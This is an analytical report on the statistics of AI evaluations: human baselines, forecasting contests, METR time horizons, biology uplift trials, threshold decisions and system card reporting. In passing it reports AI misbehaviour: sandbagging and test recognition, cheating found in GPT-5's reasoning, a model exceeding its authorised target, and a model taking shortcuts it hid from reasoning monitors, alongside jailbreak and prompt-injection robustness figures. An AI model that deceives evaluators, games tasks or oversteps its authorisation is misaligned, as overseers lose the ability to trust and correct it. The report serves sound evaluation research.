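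The same proposal calls for giving people the same tasks, instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI system. If the agent can search the web and the experts can't, its lead may come from the search engine. A tester who wants to know how the agent compares with professionals at work should let both use their normal tools. Time is harder to match, because an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person a day. The tester can report results at several time limits and costs, and state those limits in the claim.

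The human players also need an incentive to play well. In the six-player experiment, Pluribus's opponents earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their luck-adjusted results. They had no time limit and could not use software to plan their play. But the organisers asked them to play four tables at once, and later allowed six at the players' request. At four tables they played a hand about every 20 seconds. They might have played better at one table, so the result applies most directly to professionals playing several tables without software.

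The agent and the human experts should answer the same questions, so that the tester can use a paired comparison. Keeping only the questions on which the experts agreed with the answer key would be unfair, because this removes the experts' mistakes but not the agent's.

The two scores must also measure the same quantity. If each expert independently has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority vote of five experts is right 68% of the time. An agent that scores 65% is better than the average expert but worse than the group of five.

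Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, report the number of people in their human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their results, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score, they must justify the choice. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and give another reference point for interpreting the result. Some safety tests compare people with and without a model's help, which measures how much the model helps rather than whether it is superhuman.

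### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting is a useful test of these standards because AI systems improved very quickly in 2026 and became good enough that the choice of comparison matters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters with teams of ten bots. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

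The design is stronger than that of most human baselines. According to Metaculus's analysis of the spring round, both teams forecast the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, which avoids selection bias. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
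|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.1 |

*Average points per question. The summer interval follows from the score and its p-value.*

Both 2026 intervals exclude a gap close to the size of the one in 2025. They do not show that the teams were exactly equal, and Metaculus warns that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". A tester could ask whether the teams were equivalent within a chosen margin. With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would pass because its whole 90% interval, from about −4.3 to +1.8, lies within the margin. The summer result would narrowly fail because its interval runs from about −5.6 to +5.0.

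The summer round therefore gives slightly weaker evidence of equality than the spring round, even though its gap was smaller and its p-value much higher. A high p-value means the estimated gap is small compared with its standard error, which can happen because the standard error is large.

The conclusion also depends on which quantity is estimated. In spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Assuming no ties, a test of that 64% alone would clearly favour the professionals (p < 0.01), but the average score did not clearly favour them (one-sided p = 0.247). The average is the better basis for an overall claim because it counts the size of each win, but someone who mainly cares how often a forecaster comes closer would reach a different conclusion.

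### The Metaculus Cup

AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The Cup is open to people and machines, and no AI system had won it before. This result is compatible with the near-even summer comparison because the two contests measure different things.

The Cup ranks individual entrants, and its top places go to the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose that ten people and ten bots are equally good and that luck affects each of them independently. The chance that bots take both of the top two places is

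(10/20) × (9/19) = 24%

People would take both of the top two places equally often. They took both in the spring 2026 Cup, where an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That contest had only about fifty questions. Bots that rely on the same underlying models will tend to score well or badly together, which makes several of them more likely to finish near the top at once. A larger number of equally good people would make this less likely.

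The order can also change late in a contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard on 20 August, when a bot was first with 661 points and people were second and third with 621 and 588. At least one more AI system must have passed both people by the end.

The participants also differed, since Metaculus selects its professionals while anyone can enter the Cup. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten on the summer comparison's individual leaderboard, and nine of the top ten in spring.

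Combining forecasts also changes how bots compare with professionals. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually made the team worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Anyone making a claim about "AI forecasters" should therefore specify whether they mean the best single bot, a team of the best bots, or all of them.

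The Cup supports the claim that two AI systems outscored the people who entered that contest. The summer comparison supports the claim that a team of leading bots was within about 7 points of a team of professionals, in either direction. Neither shows that AI systems are better than the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence fits the weaker claim, "equal", if that means within several points.

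### An old human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI systems. It acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

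Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. People and newer AI systems did not forecast the same questions, so the comparison relies on estimates of how hard the old and new questions were. Any error in those estimates affects the measured gap between people and AI, and testing only the AI systems on more questions would not remove it.

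The Metaculus comparisons avoid this problem because both teams answered the same questions during the same months. The gap in those comparisons was also small, which makes the parity claim more plausible but can't confirm the result for superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026, which would allow a direct comparison with current AI systems.

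## When a threshold claim is warranted

An AI developer's safety policy typically describes a serious harm, names a capability that would make it much more likely, and lists the safeguards that a model with this capability needs. A threshold claim states that a model has, or has not, reached that level of capability. Because nobody can safely test most of these harms directly, testers choose tasks that represent the capability and set a cutoff score. The developer compares the model's score with the cutoff and decides whether to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release.

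Suppose a policy sets a threshold of a 20% success rate on simulated break-ins to computer networks. It should specify whether that rate is for one attempt or several, because an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. It should also specify the agent's tools, time limit and budget, and any human help.

### Rule-in and rule-out

A single run can show that a capability exists. If an agent breaks into a well-protected test network without help, it can do so at least sometimes. But the tester must document the run well enough to exclude a grading error, a hint from staff or an unintended shortcut. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, we'd expect an agent that can't do the task at all to record about one success in 100 runs.

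METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checks for such false successes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary.

Ruling a capability out is harder than ruling it in. The tester needs an upper confidence bound below the threshold. The tester also needs evidence of good elicitation, because an agent can fail for reasons that would not stop a determined attacker.

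### A line at 20%

Each threshold claim concerns one direction, so a one-sided bound is appropriate. The zero-success formula gives a 95% upper bound of 26% after 10 straight failures, which is too high to rule out a success rate of 20%. After 20 straight failures, the bound falls to 14%. Ruling out a 20% rate takes at least 14 straight failures.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 and the threshold is 20%. The observed rate of 30% is above the threshold, but the 95% lower bound is only 9%. An agent with a true rate of exactly 20% would succeed at least three times in about a third of such tests. The three successes show that the agent can do the task, but they don't show that its success rate is above 20%.

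| Runs | Successes that show a rate below 20% | Inconclusive | Successes that show a rate above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none possible | 0 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 20 | 0 | 1 to 7 | 8 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 13 | 14 to 27 | 28 or more |

*Results of one-sided exact tests at the 5% level, for independent runs.*

A small test can easily be inconclusive even when the agent is safe. With 20 runs, an agent with a true success rate of 5% has only a 36% chance of failing every run, so the test will usually be inconclusive. With 100 runs, the same agent would almost certainly pass the test.

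### Who has to prove what

A policy needs a rule for inconclusive results. It can require safeguards unless the tester shows that the rate is below the threshold, or only once the tester shows that the rate is above it. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the first rule requires safeguards and the second does not.

A developer could also weigh the costs of the two errors. Let P be the probability that the model is above the line, M the cost of missing a dangerous model, and F the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

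P > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, the developer should act when P is above 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the cutoff is 5%.

With a uniform prior over the success rate, 10 straight failures leave an 8.6% probability that the rate is above 20%. Going without safeguards is then reasonable if a miss (omitting safeguards when the rate is above 20%) is 9 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, but not if it is 19 times as bad. After 20 straight failures, the probability is 0.9%, and safeguards are worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 100 times as bad as adding unneeded ones. After 3 successes in 10 runs, the probability is 84%, so safeguards are the better choice unless adding unneeded ones is over five times as bad as a miss.

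The prior matters with so few runs. A uniform prior gives an 80% probability that the rate is above the threshold, which is too high if a slightly weaker model has just failed hundreds of runs. For a model that is much stronger than its predecessors, there may be little basis for assuming a lower probability.

The case for acting on inconclusive evidence is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. A developer can remove safeguards after a larger test, but can't recall a model whose weights are public. Requiring developers to prove safety also gives them a reason to pay for more runs. If safeguards apply only after proof of danger, a developer benefits from running a small, noisy test, just as a small experiment makes it easier to claim a tie.

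The argument against requiring proof of safety is that unnecessary safeguards may block legitimate biologists or security researchers, and that a policy that restricts nearly every model because of small tests no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. The requirement also gives the developer a reason to elicit the capability badly, since a weak scaffold makes a low score more likely.

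Requiring proof of safety is still the better default for severe harms, as long as someone independent checks the elicitation and the policy specifies how large a test must be to be conclusive. Temporary safeguards can then apply until the test is finished.

More runs can't settle every question. In its predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. METR had more access for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily judge it.

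*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate from that study that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If a policy set its threshold at a doubling, this estimate would fall on the threshold, with plausible values on both sides. The range reflects judgment about mixed evidence, so no variance ratio would narrow it.

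### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. A policy could set a threshold at a time horizon of, for example, 40 hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the suite of tasks that METR used until May 2026. The suite has 228 tasks from 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software. Engineers attempted the tasks under timed conditions, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

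In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size so that large families don't dominate.

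The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve:

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. An agent that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve of success rate against task length.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It randomly draws task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. The interval is the middle 95% of the fitted horizons after many repetitions. Drawing whole families accounts for clustering, and drawing tasks accounts for chance in which tasks the suite contains.

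### Why the intervals are so wide

METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Suppose a policy uses this measure. The interval for Opus 4.6 supports a claim that its horizon is above 4 hours. It neither establishes nor rules out a horizon of 40 hours. It appears to rule out 100 hours, but no task in the suite took longer than 30 hours, so anything above that depends on extrapolation.

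Cotra, who works at METR, says that the suite had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. If an agent solves about half of 19 independent tasks, its success rate has a standard error of up to 11 points. A small change in the success rate can also move the horizon a long way when the curve is flat. With β = 0.6, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 60% multiplies the horizon by

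1.5^(1/0.6) = 1.97

A change of one standard error in the success rate on long tasks can double or halve the estimated horizon. Medium-length tasks also constrain the curve, but less so once the agent solves nearly all of them.

Repeating runs on the same tasks does little to reduce variance. METR's page describes six runs per task, but Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if METR's curve were right and the runs were independent. Most of the variance lies between tasks, as with other coding agents, so the suite needs more long tasks.

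Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, even if every attempt succeeded.

### Choices that can move the estimate across a line

Even the easiest tasks can affect the estimate. In its March note, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks.

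The choice of tasks also matters. Using only private tasks reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded a few public machine-learning tasks on which the agent scored highly. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the agent is simply good at that kind of optimisation. Under a policy with a threshold of 10 hours, the two point estimates would lead to opposite conclusions.

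A curve may also fit badly near the threshold. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The agent solved no tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the curve down.

The human times are also noisy, and the bootstrap does not account for this. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimates on average, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One correction for this would lower the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

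*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for random uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This stability is reassuring for claims about the speed of progress, because an error that affects every model equally leaves the trend unchanged. The stability doesn't help a threshold claim, which depends on the length of the horizon itself.

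Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Increasing the length of task a system can complete from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. They warn that longer tasks may not follow the relationship seen so far.

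When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. It then added much longer tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

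Faisal also reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. If these are as noisy as the earlier estimates, a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take an expert anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. The update gives good evidence that horizons have grown a great deal since Opus 4.6, but it would not settle whether a model's horizon is above or below 40 hours.

### Does access to a model help novices?

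Some policies concern uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. The natural test is a randomised trial in which only one of two groups is allowed to use language models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use ordinary online resources, and 77 could also use leading language models with safety classifiers switched off.

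The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) succeeded, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

If a policy set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate, this result would be inconclusive. It does not show that the models helped, and it does not rule out that they more than doubled the chance of success. Even an increase as large as 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 250 people per group to detect with 80% power in a one-sided test.

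Other outcomes were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with them and 55.3% without (one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (p = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.025 would normally be, because excluding people after randomisation can make the groups differ and because the researchers tested several tasks.

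Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. For a typical task of this kind, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. A developer still could not rule out a doubling. A developer whose threshold is a threefold increase could rule that out, but only for a typical single task, for novices like those in the trial, and for models from mid-2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial can't rule out a threefold increase for a model released in late 2026.

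### Getting more from an uplift trial

Covariate adjustment uses a control variate measured before the trial, such as a test score, to remove some of the variance caused by chance differences between the groups. This again leaves about 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the test score and the outcome within groups.

In the biology trial, nonverbal reasoning predicted success in cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.95 in the group without language models. If that ratio is for one standard deviation of the reasoning score, the correlation with success is about 0.3, and adjusting for the score would reduce the required sample by about a tenth. For an outcome that only 6% of people achieve, the same odds ratio implies a correlation of about 0.16 and a reduction of under 3%. Adjustment therefore helps less with rare outcomes, which matter most for many policies.

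A crossover design can save much more. Each person does one task with the model and a similar one without it, in random order, and the tester analyses the difference within each person. For N people, an outcome variance of v and a correlation r between a person's two results, the variances of the estimated effect are

two separate groups: 4v / N

crossover: 2v(1 − r) / N

With r = 0.5, the crossover design needs a quarter as many people, although each does twice as much work.

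In a crossover, people may carry what they learn from the first task into the second. Someone who learned cell culture with a model's help would still know it after losing access. This would raise their score without the model and make the measured uplift too small, which is a serious problem in a test meant to rule uplift out. A crossover is therefore a poor fit for an eight-week laboratory course and better suited to short, unrelated computer tasks.

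For such tasks, the number of people can still limit the conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without scientific backgrounds did multiple written and multiple-choice tests over two months, while 47 people with scientific backgrounds typically did one long task each. Asking the same 10 people more questions cannot make up for the small size of the group.

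### Errors that remain with any number of runs

Of the biases that variance reduction leaves in place, four are particularly important for rule-outs:

- **Weak elicitation.** A poor scaffold, a small budget or unclear instructions can hide an ability that an attacker would find. METR tries several scaffolds on a small development set and fixes spurious failures before it runs the main test.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** A model may fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
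- **Recognising tests.** A model that can tell it is being tested may behave more cautiously than it would in real use, so a low rate of harmful actions may not carry over.
- **Unrepresentative tasks.** An agent may fail a simulated attack because the simulation demands one particular method, when a real attacker could use another.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes checks for some of these problems in GPT-5. An AI review of the model's written reasoning suggested GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. Reviewing the written reasoning works only if it reveals what the model is doing. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

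Contamination (prior exposure to the answers) usually inflates scores, so it threatens rule-ins more than rule-outs. Tasks that are easier or tidier than real work can also make a model look more capable than it is. Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. In a January note, METR reported that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

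A narrower interval can make a biased result more misleading. Suppose the threshold is 20%, and a model would succeed in 30% of runs with good tools but succeeds in only 15% of the test runs because the tester's scaffold often loses track of files.

| Runs | 95% upper bound if 15% of runs succeed | Chance of wrongly ruling out a rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 4% |
| 100 | 22% | 35% |
| 400 | 18% | 82% |

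*An invented example, with one-sided exact bounds.*

With 20 runs, the test is nearly always inconclusive, but with 400 it will probably lead to the false conclusion that a dangerous model is below the threshold. A method with a variance ratio of 20 would make that error about as likely with only 20 runs.

Variance reduction can still help testers find the bias, because a paired comparison of two scaffolds needs fewer runs to show that one of them is lowering the model's success rate. Testers can then allow for any bias they may have missed. If they think better tools could at most double the measured success rate, they should require an upper bound below 10% instead of 20%, which takes 29 straight failures instead of 14.

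## How laboratories and evaluators report results

An agent's score means little unless readers know how the tester produced it. Developers publish scores mainly for two purposes. Capability benchmarks show customers what a model can do, and dangerous-capability tests help decide which safeguards it needs. For both kinds of result, the same seven facts about how the tester produced the score determine what conclusions it can support.

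| Item | Capability benchmark | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and runs | Number of tasks, runs per task, and any clusters of similar tasks | The same, plus the number of attempts an attacker might make |
| Interval | An error bar, and whether it covers new tasks or only these | A one-sided bound on the side that the claim needs |
| Comparison | Task-by-task differences from the other model | Task-by-task differences from the last model tested |
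| Human baseline | Number of people, their skill, tools and time | The same, with the number in each group if the test measures uplift |
| Elicitation | Scaffold, budget and model configuration | The same, plus which safeguards were off and checks for deliberate failure |
| Rules fixed beforehand | Metric, versions tried, stopping rule | Threshold, stopping rule, and what follows from an inconclusive result |
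| Data | The result of every run, by task | The same, with code numbers in place of hazardous tasks |

Human baselines and elicitation can be expensive. The other items take little extra work to report, because evaluators who report a percentage already have the counts used to calculate it.

### Leads on agent benchmarks

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model with other models on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 5.5 points, for a twentieth of the money.

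Whether a lead of 5.2 points could be luck depends mainly on the number of tasks. Wang found that the paired standard error of a difference is typically about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For pass/fail scores near 50%, a 5.2-point lead would be barely significant with 400 tasks (z = 2.1) and not significant with 300 (z = 1.8). Partial credit usually reduces the variance, so fewer tasks might be enough.

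OpenAI pointed out another problem with the comparison with Fable. Fable's leaderboard result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. Suppose the benchmark had 100 tasks and Fable solved half of the other 91. Its score over all 100 would be about 45% if it failed all nine missing tasks and 55% if it solved them all, so a reported lead of 5.5 points over Fable could be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. With 1,000 tasks, the range would be about 5 to 6 points.

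How to treat those nine tasks depends on the estimand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. If the fallbacks on Agents' Last Exam came from similar safeguards, a customer choosing a product should count the nine tasks using the fallback model's scores. A researcher interested in the underlying model should test it without the safeguards. Dropping the tasks measures neither quantity exactly, although comparing both models on the remaining tasks would at least be fair to each.

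At the same launch, OpenAI reported that its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. Two scores can easily be that close by chance. With 400 pass/fail tasks and scores near 50%, the 90% interval for Astra's lead would run from about −3.6 to +4.6 points. That would support a claim that the models are within 5 points of each other, but not within 0.5. The cost difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

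Sometimes the choice of scaffold affects a score more than the choice of model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's scaffold and 62.7% with the benchmark's default scaffold, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. OpenAI's scaffold kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. It also cost less to run, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

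The higher score shows what the model can do with tools built for it, while the lower one allows a comparison with other models in the same scaffold. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score in the default scaffold would credit the model with up to 37 points that came from the software around it, a mistake that error bars on the two scores would not reveal.

The time allowed also belongs in the report. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, as 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, so the newer model did not gain its 6.9 points by working longer. Under Wang's rule of thumb, that gap would be significant with about 170 pass/fail tasks.

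### Safety scores

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for one group of tests, which measure how often models refuse a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Other AI models wrote the prompts. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes them a good check on whether the new model resists unfamiliar attacks.

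The comparison with older models is less informative, because the attackers were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI says lower scores for those models are to be expected. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 5% of all possible attacks, and only a fifth of the attacks that work on one also work on the other. If a test used only attacks that beat the older model, the older model would refuse none of them and the newer one would refuse 80%, even though the two are equally robust overall. A narrow interval around each score would make this bias look like firm evidence of progress. It would be fairer to take half the attacks from those that beat the older model and half from those that beat the newer one.

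A second test measures resistance to prompt injection, in which a user or a web page supplies text meant to override an agent's instructions. For attacks hidden in outside content, the share of queries on which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would now succeed at least once about 4% of the time, compared with 54% before. With 500 tries, the attacker would still succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

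OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts more directly in another test, where attackers converse with the model and adjust their strategy. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This criterion is the same idea as pass^k and reflects what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The precision of this ratio depends more on the number of flags than on the number of tasks. If Astra had received 20 flags and Sol 40, and the flags were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.29 to 0.86. With 200 and 400 flags, it would run from 0.42 to 0.59.

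For tests that combine text and images, OpenAI writes that results generally improved and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". It mentions significance for the one decline but not for the gains. A non-significant decline also does not rule out that the new model is worse, just as the non-significant result of the Claudico match did not show a tie.

A report of a 0% failure rate should include the number of cases tested. The launch announcement says that, on a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If each model had faced 20 independent cases, ten failures against none would give p = 0.0004, which is strong evidence of an improvement. But the 95% upper limit on Astra's failure rate would still be 14%, so the result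 would be weak evidence that Astra is safe.

OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training. When a test was built matters because a model may do well on scenarios like those in its training and fail on others.

The same list of changes includes corrected results for HealthBench, a medical test, after OpenAI found a misconfiguration. Confidence intervals do not cover such errors, so a public record of corrections is valuable. The card also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable. The difference between a model's scores in two cards is therefore generally not a reliable measure of its progress.

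### Threshold decisions

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's decisions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed review of the newer system card.

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | What the decision rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical | Nothing |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High | Critical, for both models |
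| AI self-improvement | High | Below High | Critical for Astra, High for Sol |

*The last column follows from the levels that OpenAI assigned.*

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability need the most careful statistics. Mowshowitz notes that the models' results fell slightly on tests of High biological capability, but this makes little practical difference because OpenAI already treats both models as High. The tests of Critical capability matter more, and there he found small net progress. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical label in biology but is not confident that they don't. An upper bound on the success rate would help readers judge this, as long as the tests are good.

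The decision on self-improvement places one model above the threshold and another from the same release below it. The two scored almost the same on FrontierCode, although a coding benchmark measures only some of the skills needed to improve AI systems. When two similar models fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the evidence for placing one below it should include an uncertainty interval for the difference between their scores on the tests used to decide.

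OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", which makes the deciding tests easier to find. Naming those tests makes it harder for a developer to pick the results that suit it, provided the developer names them before seeing the results.

Dangerous-capability tests can be very small. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. If a model made one prediction for each and got 14 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be 43% to 85%, so the model might be no better than a coin toss. Results from the same academic may also be similar, which would make the correct interval wider.

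OpenAI calls Bio-Probe "exploratory", and it is a reasonable use of so little data. The results were private, so the model could not have read them during training. A much larger set of published experiments would give a narrower interval but might partly test the model's memory. OpenAI accepted the same tradeoff in cybersecurity. Worried that models might have seen the public problems in ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, it built an internal version with 20 vulnerabilities. Even a perfect score on 20 independent vulnerabilities would give a one-sided 95% lower limit of 86% on the success rate. That is ample to show that the capability exists, but if a model failed most of the 20, the test would not rule out a fairly high success rate.

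A developer can run the model on both the public and the private tasks, using the private set to check whether the public score is inflated and the public set to measure how the model does across a wider range of problems.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) organizes its tests around critical capability levels, the company's term for its thresholds. It has separate sections on elicitation and outside testing. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, biases that could lead evaluators to wrongly rule out a capability after a long run of failures.

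One of Google's findings is headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". This could mean that any acceleration is small, or that the evidence is too noisy to detect one. The difference matters for a safety policy. The first claim needs an upper limit, such as "no more than 20% faster", which readers can compare with the policy's threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic was more useful because it included a range.

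Checks for deliberate underperformance often rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which can omit shortcuts the model took. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally penalised a model's reasoning for mentioning shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement.

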